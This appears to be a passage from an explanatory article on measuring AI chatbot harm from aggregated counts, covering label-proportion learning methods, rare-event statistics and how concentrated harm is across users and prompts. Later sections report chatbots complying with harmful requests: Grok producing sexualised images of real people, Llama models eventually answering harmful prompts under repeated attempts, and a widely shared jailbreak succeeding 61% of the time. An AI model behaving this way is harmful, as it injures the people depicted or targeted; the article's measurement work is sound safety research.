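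Zhang, Wang and Scott (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise*, adapted the approach to neural networks and to more than two categories. Their method in effect trains a network to guess which batch a case came from. If the tutoring company has equally many conversations in May and June, 75% of harmful prompts and 49.5% of harmless prompts come from June. A prompt with harm rate η over the two months therefore comes from June with this probability:

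0.495 + 0.255η

The network outputs η, the formula converts it into a probability for June, and training compares that probability with the actual month. With more categories, such as levels of severity, each group needs as many batches as there are categories. The batches' label mixes must be linearly independent, and the overall mix must be a weighted average of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on pictures of objects, house numbers and letters. They gave each batch its own randomly chosen mix of categories, so the batches differed far more than random batches would. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one version of the method reached 79.9% accuracy with batches of 32 and 72.8% with batches of 2,048. Proportion matching fell to 29% with batches of 512 and ran out of memory beyond that. With a different network, proportion matching was more accurate with batches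 of 32, at 78.4% against 65.7%, and fell behind only with batches of 512 or more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical assumption may be impossible to verify in practice.

### If similar batches have similar averages

Patrini and colleagues let the average harmful prompt vary from batch to batch. Each batch then has two unknown averages, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts, but only one equation. To make up for the missing equations, they assume that batches with similar contents have similar averages within each class.

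Laplacian Mean Map first measures how similar each pair of batches is, for example by comparing their average features. It then looks for class averages that reproduce the contents of each batch, with a penalty when similar batches get very different averages. The remaining step is the same as in MeanMap. For harm counts, this method could pool information across neighbouring weeks or countries with a common language, while an unusual exam week would have less influence on estimates for the rest of the year.

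The method also has an optional second stage. It assigns labels that agree with every batch total and fit the current predictor as well as possible, trains a new predictor on those labels, and repeats.

Patrini and colleagues tested the methods on batches like those in published statistics. They grouped census records of 299,285 people by race, job or country, then removed the feature used for grouping. With five batches, one for each racial category, their best method had an AUC of 89.9%, compared with 94.3% for a predictor trained on individual labels. They saw this result as a warning about privacy.

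Using more batches didn't always help. The best AUC with 42 batches based on country was 77.5%, while MeanMap reached 90.4% with nine batches based on job. One version of Laplacian Mean Map reached only 60.7% with those nine batches.

The most worrying results came from data on 8,124 mushrooms, grouped into ten batches by cap colour. One of the two-stage methods had an AUC of 3.3%, so it ranked the mushrooms almost perfectly backwards, while another reached 99.7%. Researchers could tell which method had worked because they had the individual labels. A company with only monthly harm counts would lack those labels, and might end up with a predictor that gave its safest prompts the highest harm scores.

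### If each label depends only on its own prompt

If we assume that harmful prompts look alike in every batch, the same prompt can have different harm rates in different batches. In the tutoring example, prompts that mention medication have a harm rate of 4.8% in May and 13.4% in June. That could be right if the label reflects something hidden that became more common in June, such as a student's state of mind. But if the label describes the model's reply and the model hasn't changed, the same prompt should have the same harm rate in both months.

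Ma and colleagues' method, moment matching, assumes that η(x) stays fixed and that each label depends only on its own prompt, not on the batch or the other labels. The batches can then group similar prompts in any way.

Under this assumption, the harm count is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities. Its distribution is called Poisson binomial, or Poisson multinomial when there are more than two categories. Proportion matching uses only the average of this distribution, while moment matching also uses how often two or more members of a batch have particular labels.

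If users repeatedly send a batch of two prompts that each have a harm rate of 50%, the harm count is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. If the harm rates are instead 100% and 0%, the count is always 1. The average count is 1 in both cases, so proportion matching can't distinguish them, even though a count of 2 occurs only in the first case.

In a batch of k conversations with H harmful ones, the share of pairs in which both are harmful is:

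H(H − 1) / (k(k − 1))

If 3 of 10 conversations are harmful, both conversations are harmful in 6 of the 90 ordered pairs, or about 6.7%. The predicted share is the average of h(xᵢ)h(xⱼ) over all pairs of different prompts in the batch. Training brings the predicted share closer to the observed one, and does the same for the ordinary harm shares. For two different categories c and d with counts n_c and n_d in a batch of k, the share of ordered pairs with the first conversation in c and the second in d is n_c n_d / (k(k − 1)). The method can also use groups of three or more.

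The analyst can tell from the pair count that one of the two prompts always fails, but not which one. To find out, the analyst needs batches where one of them, or a similar prompt, appears without the other.

Ma and colleagues match moments because calculating the exact probability of a count takes a lot of computation when there are many categories. For ten categories and a batch of 64, the best available algorithm would take more than 10¹⁶ steps. With only two categories, the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the batch size. An analyst with yes-or-no harm labels could therefore use the exact probabilities, which retain all the information in the count.

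If the class of predictors includes the true rates, a predictor that minimises the expected mismatch must reproduce the true rates' moments in essentially every batch. Using more moments can only narrow the choice of predictors, but Ma and colleagues haven't proved that it narrows to the true rates, so the method has no full guarantee of consistency. They say that such a proof is difficult for real batches because hidden factors may link the labels. For example, cells from one patient's blood may share traits that no image shows.

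### The 2026 experiments

Ma and colleagues tested moment matching on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. The last two have 100 categories each. They formed batches of 16, 32, 64 and 128 images in three ways. For random batches, they shuffled the images. For cluster batches, they grouped images by visual features and drew each batch from a different mix of these groups. For share-first batches, they chose the proportions of the categories and then drew images to match. The table gives the average accuracy over the four batch sizes.

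| Images | Batches | EasyLLP | Proportion matching | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 29.4% | 79.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cluster | 10.9% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Share-first | 34.5% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.8% | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cluster | 0.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Share-first | 2.1% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| miniImageNet | Random | 1.6% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
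| miniImageNet | Cluster | 1.0% | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| miniImageNet | Share-first | 1.6% | 39.8% | 43.7% |

Moment matching had the highest average of the 11 methods in all nine settings, though its lead over proportion matching was small on cluster batches. On cluster batches, EasyLLP and the centred estimate put every image in the same category. The researchers attribute this to negative loss values, which let a network keep lowering its loss without learning anything useful. EasyLLP also did badly on random batches, so structured batches can't be the only cause.

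The benefit of varied batches was clearest at the largest batch size. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-100, proportion matching reached 17.7% accuracy on random batches and 46.1% on cluster batches. Moment matching reached 23.8% on random batches and 45.7% on cluster batches.

These photographs are a poor test of whether η(x) stays fixed, because their labels are more predictable than those on a chatbot's replies. A picture of a cat is nearly always labeled "cat", whichever batch it is in, so the harm-rate conflict in the tutoring example hardly arises.

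A test on blood cells came closer to real batches. It used 13 types of cell in 245 batches, which averaged 105 cells each, with most containing the cells of a single patient. Moment matching classified 93.9% of cells correctly. The older method by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did slightly better, at 94.1%, but was worse on rare types. Averaged over the types, moment matching recognised 71% of cells and the older method 57%. The average for moment matching fell to 53% when it used groups of up to three cells instead of eight. This suggests that the additional moments matter most for rare categories. However, the researchers used test labels to choose the best point in each training run, and they also relied on test labels in most of the experiments on random batches.

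*Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to match its average prediction in each batch to the reported shares, and also gives every case a definite label. It chooses the most probable set of labels that agrees exactly with the batch totals. With yes-or-no harm labels, if a batch is reported to contain H harmful prompts, this would mean marking the H highest-scoring prompts as harmful. The network then trains on these labels, except where it gives the chosen label a probability below 60%.

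The method was almost as accurate as training on individual labels on four of five image datasets. The table shows its accuracy on random batches, the only kind tested.

| Images | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Clothing | 95.9% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
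| miniImageNet | 66.9% | 19.0% | 74.0% |

The 60% cut-off could be too high for harm counts. If even the most dangerous prompts lead to harm only one time in ten, an accurate predictor never gives "harmful" a probability as high as 60%. The program would then discard all the harmful labels and train only on the harmless ones.

### Which assumption suits harm counts

None of these experiments used harm labels from AI conversations, so the choice of method has to depend on how the batches were formed. If they were grouped by topic, MeanMap and the noisy-label methods are a poor choice, because harmful coding requests don't look like harmful health questions. Proportion matching and moment matching are more suitable, provided the same model and the same classifier handled every topic. If batches were grouped by week, a model update would change η(x). The analyst could include the model version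 as a feature of each prompt, but would then need enough batches from each version. If batches were grouped by country, language would change what harmful prompts look like, and Laplacian Mean Map could allow for some of this variation.

The developer's own analyst is best placed to use these methods, because they can form the batches from groups whose harm rates are likely to differ. An auditor could then send the highest-scoring prompts to the model to check whether they cause harm.

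The medication calculation requires only the frequency of a word or subject in each batch, so the public could attempt it if a developer published those frequencies with its harm counts.

A business customer could use proportion matching or MeanMap on its monthly counts without asking the developer for special batches. But a neural network could match twelve monthly counts in many ways, so the customer would do better to use a simple predictor with a handful of features. It should also read a few hundred of the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations to check whether the predictor has ranked them backwards.

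## How rarity weakens the signal in a count

Most tests of LLP have used labels far more common than harm. In the test where cats made up 10% of the photographs, almost every random batch of 100 would contain at least one cat. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, 99% of batches that size contain no harm. Brahmbhatt and colleagues point out that when batches hardly differ in their totals, a predictor that assigns every case the average rate matches the totals almost perfectly, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases.

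### Chance variation in small counts

Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and each weekly batch has 10,000 conversations, so the expected count of harmful conversations is one. By chance, about 37% of batches will have none, 37% will have one, 18% will have two and 8% will have three or more. A count of zero one week and two the next is therefore almost no evidence that the harm rate changed.

The standard deviation of a rare-event count is roughly the square root of the expected count, so it is 100% of the expected count when that count is 1, but only 10% when it is 100. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% therefore takes about a million conversations. Detecting a doubling of that rate between two batches at three standard errors would take about 270,000 conversations in each. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tutoring company with a million conversations a year should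 expect about eight harmful ones a month, and any monthly count from 3 to 14 would be unremarkable.

Labelling every conversation doesn't remove this problem. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and proved that when events are rare, the standard errors of the weights shrink with the square root of the number of events, not of the number of records. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for tests of whether an event is related to another variable.

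Wang also showed that an analyst can discard most of the non-events and lose almost no precision, as long as the remaining ones far outnumber the events. Copying the events to balance the data takes more computation and can make the estimates worse. But an analyst who has only totals can't discard just the harmless conversations, because the totals don't identify them. The exception is a batch with a count of zero, in which every conversation must be harmless.

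### A dangerous prompt type that makes up 1% of traffic

Suppose questions about extreme dieting make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic and have a harm rate of 50 per 10,000, while the rate for everything else is 1 per 10,000. The base rate is then 1.49 per 10,000, and dieting questions account for about a third of all harmful conversations.

A random batch of 1,000,000 conversations contains 10,000 dieting questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. A batch with 100 more dieting questions than average has only 0.49 more harmful conversations on average, because the two harm rates differ by 0.0049. The harm count averages 149 and varies by about 12 through chance alone, so the signal in a typical batch is about 0.04 times the noise.

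Combining m batches improves this ratio by a factor of √m. To detect the difference at three standard errors, √m must be about 3/0.04, or 75, which means about 5,600 batches. Larger batches wouldn't reduce this number, because the signal and the noise would grow in proportion.

With individual labels, about 187,000 conversations would be enough. About 28 would be harmful, nine of them about dieting. The table shows what an analyst would need with random batches and a simple regression of each batch's harm count on its number of dieting questions.

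| Conversations per batch | Batches needed | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (individual labels) | 187,000 | 187,000 |
| 10 | 23,700 | 237,000 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 740,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,800 | 5.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5,600 | 5.6 billion |

Batches of ten are nearly as good as individual labels here. A harmful conversation shares its batch with only nine others, and usually none of them is about dieting, so the analyst seldom links harm to the wrong type. But in a batch of a million, every harmful conversation appears alongside about 10,000 dieting questions, whatever its own topic.

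An analyst who can choose what goes into each batch can do far better with large ones. Suppose dieting questions make up 0.5% of one batch of 1,000,000 and 1.5% of another. The expected harm counts are:

5,000 × 0.005 + 995,000 × 0.0001 = 124.5

15,000 × 0.005 + 985,000 × 0.0001 = 173.5

The gap is 49 and its standard error is the square root of 124.5 + 173.5, or about 17.3, so the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Two million conversations in these two batches are nearly as informative as 5.6 billion in random batches of the same size.

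The information comes from the difference in composition, about 100 times the standard deviation for random batches of this size. If the shares were 0% and 2%, the analyst could get the same 2.8 standard errors with a quarter of the traffic.

Rarity also makes such comparisons fragile. If the rate for everything else were 1.5 per 10,000 in the second batch instead of 1, that batch would have about 49 more harmful conversations, enough to account for the whole gap between the batches. A model update or a slightly higher rate of false flags could easily cause a change of this size. The developer's analyst can avoid the problem by taking both batches from the same period, randomly assigning three-quarters of the dieting questions to one batch and a quarter to the other, and then filling both with a random split of everything else.

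### Rare signals in particle physics

Physicists looking for new particles also can't label individual collisions, but they can compare two sets, one of which may contain more of the rare signal. In a method called Classification Without Labels, they train a program to tell the two sets apart and hope it learns to recognise the signal. Scott and Zhang's noisy-label method for LLP uses the same idea.

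*Comparing Weak- and Unsupervised Methods for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that one version of this method could raise test signals to the level physicists require for a discovery, but only if there were at least about four signal events per 1,000 background events. A program that learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged unusual ones depended less on how rare the signal was. The threshold varies with the signals and the amount of data, so it doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, but a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is only about a quarter of that threshold.

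If there is no signal, the program will probably learn some random difference between the two sets, according to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026). The program performs better when the signal is larger and, according to *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023), when the two sets differ more in their share of signal. An analyst comparing two weeks with nearly equal harm rates would risk training a predictor to recognise whatever else had changed, such as the topics in the news.

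### Predicting rare sales from totals

*Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest large test with real data, a public competition that Criteo ran with the AdKDD workshop in 2021. The 177 participants tried to predict which ads would lead to clicks and sales. About 10% of the ads led to a click and 0.5% to a sale.

The organisers had records of 88 million ads, each with 19 features, but gave participants only totals from them. For each feature and each pair of features, a table listed the number of ads, clicks and sales for every combination of values with at least ten ads. This made 190 tables, and each ad could contribute to all of them. The organisers added random noise to every count to protect privacy. Participants also received about 100,000 individually labelled ads and a million unlabelled ones whose outcomes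 they had to predict.

Most teams started from the small labelled set. For each ad, they looked up the click or sale rates of its features in the tables, added these rates as new features, and trained an ordinary predictor on the result.

The winning team fitted a logistic model to the totals. Training such a model requires comparing the actual number of sales for each combination of features with the number the model predicts. The tables supplied noisy versions of the actual numbers, and the team estimated the predicted numbers by running the model on the million unlabelled ads and scaling up the results. It then adjusted the model's weights to bring the two closer together. MeanMap relies on the same fact about logistic models, but it has to infer the average features of the positive cases, which Criteo's tables gave almost directly.

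The scores below show how much each method reduced the log loss, compared with always predicting the average rate.

| Data used | Sales | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels for all 88 million ads | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| Tables and some individual records (winning team) | 32.2% | 29.5% |
| Tables only | 28.4% | 26.5% |

The winner's log loss for sales was only 2.35% higher than that of a model trained on all the individual labels, and the runner-up's was 4.82% higher. The winner did well partly because it trained on the unlabelled ads it had to predict. This would rarely be possible in practice, but Diemert and colleagues found that the advantage was modest. Removing the noise from the tables would have made almost no difference to the winning method.

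Even so, with more unlabelled records than the competition provided, the winning method predicted clicks only about as well as a model trained on individual labels for a tenth of the ads. Diemert and colleagues concluded that the industry would need either a better way to share private data or a breakthrough in learning from totals alone.

The method behind the last row uses the tables to generate artificial ads to replace the missing unlabelled records. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (Gilotte, Ben Yahmed and Rohde, 2022) developed this approach further, using a model that reproduces the totals for every pair of features but is otherwise as random as possible. It again scored 26.5% on the competition's data. Simplifying features that had many possible values raised the score to 28.5%, compared with 30.3% for a model trained on individual records with the same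 simplified features. However, the simplification relied on 4 million individual records, so the higher score didn't come from totals alone.

The method can fail when a pattern involves three features. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which one feature records whether two others differ, and the chance of a positive label is 75% if they do and 25% if they don't. No table includes all three features together, so the model treats the difference as two independent clues and predicts 90% and 10%. They looked for such failures in 220 sets of three features from the competition's data and found none. The problem could be worse for harmful prompts, since a request may be dangerous only because of a particular combination of topic, purpose and user.

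Individual labels were even more important in a test at Twitter. *Challenges and approaches to privacy preserving post-click conversion prediction* (O'Brien, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2022) simulated losing individual sales labels for iPhone users while keeping them for Android users. A model trained only on the Android labels lost more than half of its predictive performance. The researchers then used the remaining labels to learn how sales relate to what users do after seeing an ad, such as where on the ad they click. They estimated the missing labels from this relationship and used group totals only to adjust the estimates. The new model kept about 94% of the original performance.

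A chatbot developer might similarly learn how harm relates to later signals, such as a thumbs-down or a request for a new answer. But users who agree to share their data may behave differently from those who refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that labels from people with older iPhone software were a poor substitute for labels from everyone else.

### Why harm is harder to predict than sales

A sale rate of 0.5% is 50 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. A table entry covering 10,000 ads would include about 50 sales, while one covering 10,000 conversations would include about one harmful conversation. By Wang's result, estimating a model's weights equally well would take about 50 times as many conversations as ads, even with individual labels.

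Sales are also easier to record than harms. A shop knows whether someone bought something, but a harm label is usually a classifier's judgment. Criteo's ads came with 19 ready-made features, while someone has to turn a prompt's text into features before making a table. A low average log loss may be enough to set ad prices, but it doesn't guarantee that a predictor will find the few prompts that nearly always lead to harm.

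Even advertising researchers often make rare outcomes more common before they train a model. For *CriteoPrivateAds*, a later dataset of 100 million ads, Criteo raised the click rate to about 36% by removing unclicked ads. To represent a real click rate of 0.1%, an analyst has to give each remaining unclicked ad about 560 times the weight of a clicked one. Wang's work supports this kind of thinning, but Criteo could do it only because it knew which ads people had clicked.

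The developer's analyst could build tables like Criteo's from conversations, with a row for each combination of topic, language and model version, and combine them with a small labelled sample. The public can at least check whether a change in a published harm rate is larger than chance would explain, but only if the developer also publishes the number of conversations.

A business customer that already suspects a prompt type should label some conversations of that type itself. In the dieting example, about 1,900 dieting questions would contain nine or ten harmful ones on average, enough to show at three standard errors that their harm rate is above the base rate. The developer's monthly counts would supply the base rate. The customer could hardly measure it by hand, because 1,900 random conversations would probably include no harmful ones.

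## Whether a few users or prompts cause most of the harm

A developer has to identify users to suspend them, but it can judge whether suspensions would help by knowing only how concentrated the harm is. An analyst can measure that concentration without seeing names or prompts, using a tally of how many users had no harmful conversations in a month, one, two, and so on. Published averages give less information, but they rule out some possibilities.

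### Flagged messages per user

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* applies OpenAI's shares for psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, to roughly 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages. This gives about 560,000 flagged users and 1.8 million flagged messages a week, an average of 3.2 messages per user. The average is rough because Gizmodo gives no date for the message total and OpenAI's percentages are rounded. Rounding alone means the average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.2.

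The average shows that flagged messages cluster. ChatGPT users send 22 or 23 messages a week on average. If every message had the same 1-in-10,000 chance of a flag, hardly anyone would send two flagged messages in a week, and the 1.8 million flagged messages would come from nearly 1.8 million people instead of 560,000. But much of this clustering could occur within single conversations, since describing a delusion probably takes more than one message.

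It is unclear how evenly the messages are spread among the 560,000 people. Each person may have sent three or four, or 99% of them may have sent one each while the other 5,600 sent about 222 each, which would be 69% of the total. The average only limits how many people can be heavy senders. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, at most about a quarter of the 560,000 can have sent ten or more.

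The same division gives 4.5 messages per user for emotional reliance and 7.5 for suicide. The suicide figure is at best an upper bound, because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users.

A monthly figure would help the public see whether the same people have problems week after week. Suppose the same group of people uses ChatGPT in each of four weeks, and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The monthly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and 0.28% if nobody showed signs in more than one week.

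### Counting repeat cases

Suppose 1% of a company's conversations are harmful and each user has 100 conversations. If everyone carries the same risk, the number of harmful conversations per user follows a binomial distribution, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.99. If some users are riskier than others, the average stays the same but the variance grows. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion. For t conversations per user, an average harm rate p and a variance V in the rates of different users:

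variance of the counts = t p(1 − p) + t(t − 1)V

The analyst can measure everything in this equation except V, and so can solve for it.

A common model for such data is the beta-binomial. It assumes that users' harm rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average is 1%, but most users have rates near zero and a few have much higher ones. The table compares this case with one in which everyone has the same rate.

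| Harmful conversations out of 100 | Users, if all have a 1% rate | Users, if rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 7.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 26.1% | 7.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 6.9% |

When rates vary like this, the variance of the counts is 9.9, ten times the binomial figure. Solving for V gives 0.0009, so users' rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The riskiest 10% of users account for about 80% of the harm. The company's total harm count would look the same whether or not rates varied between users.

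Rarity is less of an obstacle here than for methods that use only totals. If a million users have 22 conversations each and the overall harm rate is 1 in 10,000, about 2,200 conversations will be harmful. If everyone carries the same risk, only about two users will have more than one harmful conversation. If 1% of users have a harm rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero, about 200 users will have more than one.

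To tell whether a few users cause most of the harm, the analyst needs counts of harmful conversations for each user over time. Without these, two harmful conversations from one person look the same as one each from two people. Weekly totals for all users combined are not enough, because if they vary more than chance would explain, it is probably because harm was more common in some weeks than in others.

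A developer can make the link through its accounts. The tutoring company could send a code for each student along with the prompts, and the developer could return only the tally. The company would then know whether a handful of students accounted for most of the harm, but not which ones. If some students had many more conversations than others, the developer would have to split the tally by number of conversations, because heavy use alone can produce repeat cases.

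The tally can't show why harm clusters. Suppose all users start with a 1% risk, but a harmful first conversation raises the risk in the next one to 10%, and later conversations keep adjusting it up or down. With the right adjustments, this process produces exactly the same table as the beta-binomial. The cause matters because the developer might restrict the accounts of people who are riskier from the start, but would do better to step in after the first bad conversation if it leads to others. A classifier can also create false clusters, for example by repeatedly flagging a novelist who is working on a chapter about psychosis.

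### How much a few observations per user reveal

The beta distribution is only an assumption about how users differ. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) worked out how much an analyst can learn without assuming a particular distribution. In their simplest example, someone flips each of many coins twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest land once on each side, nearly all the coins must be fair. If instead half the coins always landed heads and half always landed tails, the overall share of heads would be the same, but no coin would land on both sides.

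Their method extends this reasoning to t conversations per user, from which the analyst can estimate the average harm rate, the average squared rate, and so on up to the average of the rate to the power t. Statisticians call these averages moments. As in Ma and colleagues' moment matching, the analyst estimates them from the shares of pairs, triples and larger groups in which every conversation was harmful. Here, however, each group comes from a single user, and the analyst averages the shares over all users. A program then searches for a distribution of rates whose moments match these estimates.

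The error is the average gap between the true rates and the estimated rates when each set is sorted from lowest to highest. With enough users, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of conversations per user. A simpler method uses each user's observed share of harmful conversations as their harm rate, and its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t. Going from 10 to 40 conversations per user would cut the error to a quarter with the first method and to half with the simpler one. Observed shares also exaggerate the differences between users. With five conversations each, a user with one harmful conversation would appear to have a harm rate of 20%.

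Adding users can't entirely make up for having few observations of each. Tian and colleagues proved that with t observations per user, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many users there are. This is because the observations can identify at most the first t moments of the distribution, and quite different distributions can share those moments. With ten conversations per user, the limit is 2.5 percentage points.

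For rare harms, that guarantee is too loose to be useful. If the average harm rate is 0.1%, an estimate that nobody ever had a harmful conversation would be off by only 0.1 percentage points. Tian and colleagues designed their method for rates that are not tiny. With rarer events, an analyst can still use the number of repeat cases to show that harm is concentrated, but can recover much less of the distribution's detailed shape.

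They tested the method on 25,156 regular airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left late. Using only six or ten records per flight, they recovered a distribution of delay rates very close to the one in the full data. They also used Norwegian records of about 8,000 dog litters to test whether some litters had a higher chance of producing males. The average squared rate was about 0.249, almost exactly the 0.25 expected if every litter had an even chance. The method can therefore also show when there is no noticeable concentration.

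Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied an older approach that picks the distribution under which the observed tally is most probable. They trace the problem to the 1960s, when F. M. Lord wanted to estimate the spread of ability among people who had taken a short test. With N users, the method's error shrinks like 1/t until t reaches roughly the logarithm of N, and then like 1/√(t log N) over a much longer range. No method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Matching moments, by contrast, breaks down when t is large because the higher moments become too noisy.

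Vinayak and colleagues also point out that when every user has the same number of observations, the tally contains all the information in the data about the distribution. Knowing which users had which counts helps only in judging individuals. In the example with 100 conversations each, an analyst who knew that a particular user had five harmful ones would estimate that person's rate at 4.6% under the beta-binomial, but at 1% if everyone had the same risk. An analyst with only the tally could not identify that user.

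### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

The same reasoning applies to prompts. For a prompt with harm rate η(x), the chance of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is 1 − (1 − η(x))ᵏ. The average of this chance over many prompts depends on how their harm rates are spread. The table shows three sets of prompts that all have an average harm rate of 1%.

| Prompts with at least one harmful reply | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
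|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% rate | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Rates follow the beta distribution above | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) uses this relationship to explain why success rates rise differently for one prompt than for an average over many. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many prompts, however, researchers found that success rates approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this happens only if enough prompts have success rates very close to zero. Those prompts keep the average below 100% long after the easy ones have succeeded.

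They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had repeatedly tried to get chatbots to answer. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law on the harmful requests. It eventually answered every one, so there was no large group of very resistant prompts to slow the curve.

A developer or auditor could reveal much about how harm rates vary across prompts, without releasing any prompts, by publishing the share of test prompts that got at least one harmful reply after 1, 100 and 1,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on a single try and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

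The curve is less informative about the lowest rates. A prompt with no harmful replies in 1,000 attempts could have a rate of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues handle such prompts by fitting a distribution that puts the right share of prompts below the limit of measurement, so the estimated rates below that limit depend on the shape of the distribution they chose.

### Evidence on users

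The most detailed study of ChatGPT users is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of the chatbot's voice mode to detect emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They linked the labels to internal user identifiers without reading the conversations.

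For most cues, most users triggered the classifier rarely, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. Users in the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. However, these cues are not harms in themselves, and the researchers had selected people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The pattern of variation may be different among ordinary users.

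Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied a clearer harm in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They examined about 50,000 public conversations from early 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced an image. They confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied, nearly all probably without that person's consent.

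| Users | Number | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed case | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more | 170 | 56.2% |
| Nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 20.3% |

Users averaged 1.8 cases each, fewer than the 3.2 flagged messages in the ChatGPT calculation, but nine people accounted for a fifth of the total. Blocking each user after the first confirmed case would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45%, even if nobody had opened a new account. Fontana and colleagues similarly conclude that targeted restrictions could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

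The true concentration was probably higher, because the researchers collected only a sample of Grok's conversations. If a sample included one conversation in ten, about 80% of the users with five abusive requests who appeared in it would appear only once.

A few heavy users can produce most of a total. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of its English conversations involved fiction, including role-play and erotica. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Among the users who had fiction conversations, 2% produced more than 80% of those conversations.

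Fiction also accounted for 67,744 of the 94,870 conversations that automatic tools had labelled toxic. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many of these came from the heaviest users, but the Duncan–Davis reasoning gives a minimum. Everyone outside the top 2% produced fewer than about 39,000 fiction conversations. Even if all of those were toxic, the top 2% produced at least 28,700 toxic ones, or 30% of all the toxic conversations in the collection. "Toxic" here mostly means sexual. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that one of the two labelling tools classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages it found as sexual.

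User counts from WildChat are uncertain because the dataset identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. One person may use several addresses, and several people may share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) warns that these addresses are far less reliable than the logins and cookies available for Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same region that had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

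Harm isn't always this concentrated. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that toxic posts came from many users with low to moderate levels of toxicity, not from a few extremely toxic ones. The study looked at people writing to each other, so chatbots may differ, but its finding is a reason to measure concentration separately for each kind of harm.

### Evidence on prompts

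A few prompts can cause a lot of harm even when many people send them. The WildChat paper counted how often users sent seven well-known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules). 56 users sent one of them a total of 408 times, and it worked 61% of the time. Blocking that text would have stopped all 56 users from using it, while suspending one user would have left the other 55 able to send it.

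Users often revise a prompt and send it again, and these revisions are harder to identify than exact copies. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) grouped 275,635 requests for stories in a larger version of WildChat by the similarity of their opening words. About three-quarters belonged to a group with at least one other request, and those groups had nine members on average. Of the prompts they could match to an earlier version, 94% came from a different conversation, so studying each conversation separately would miss most of the revisions.

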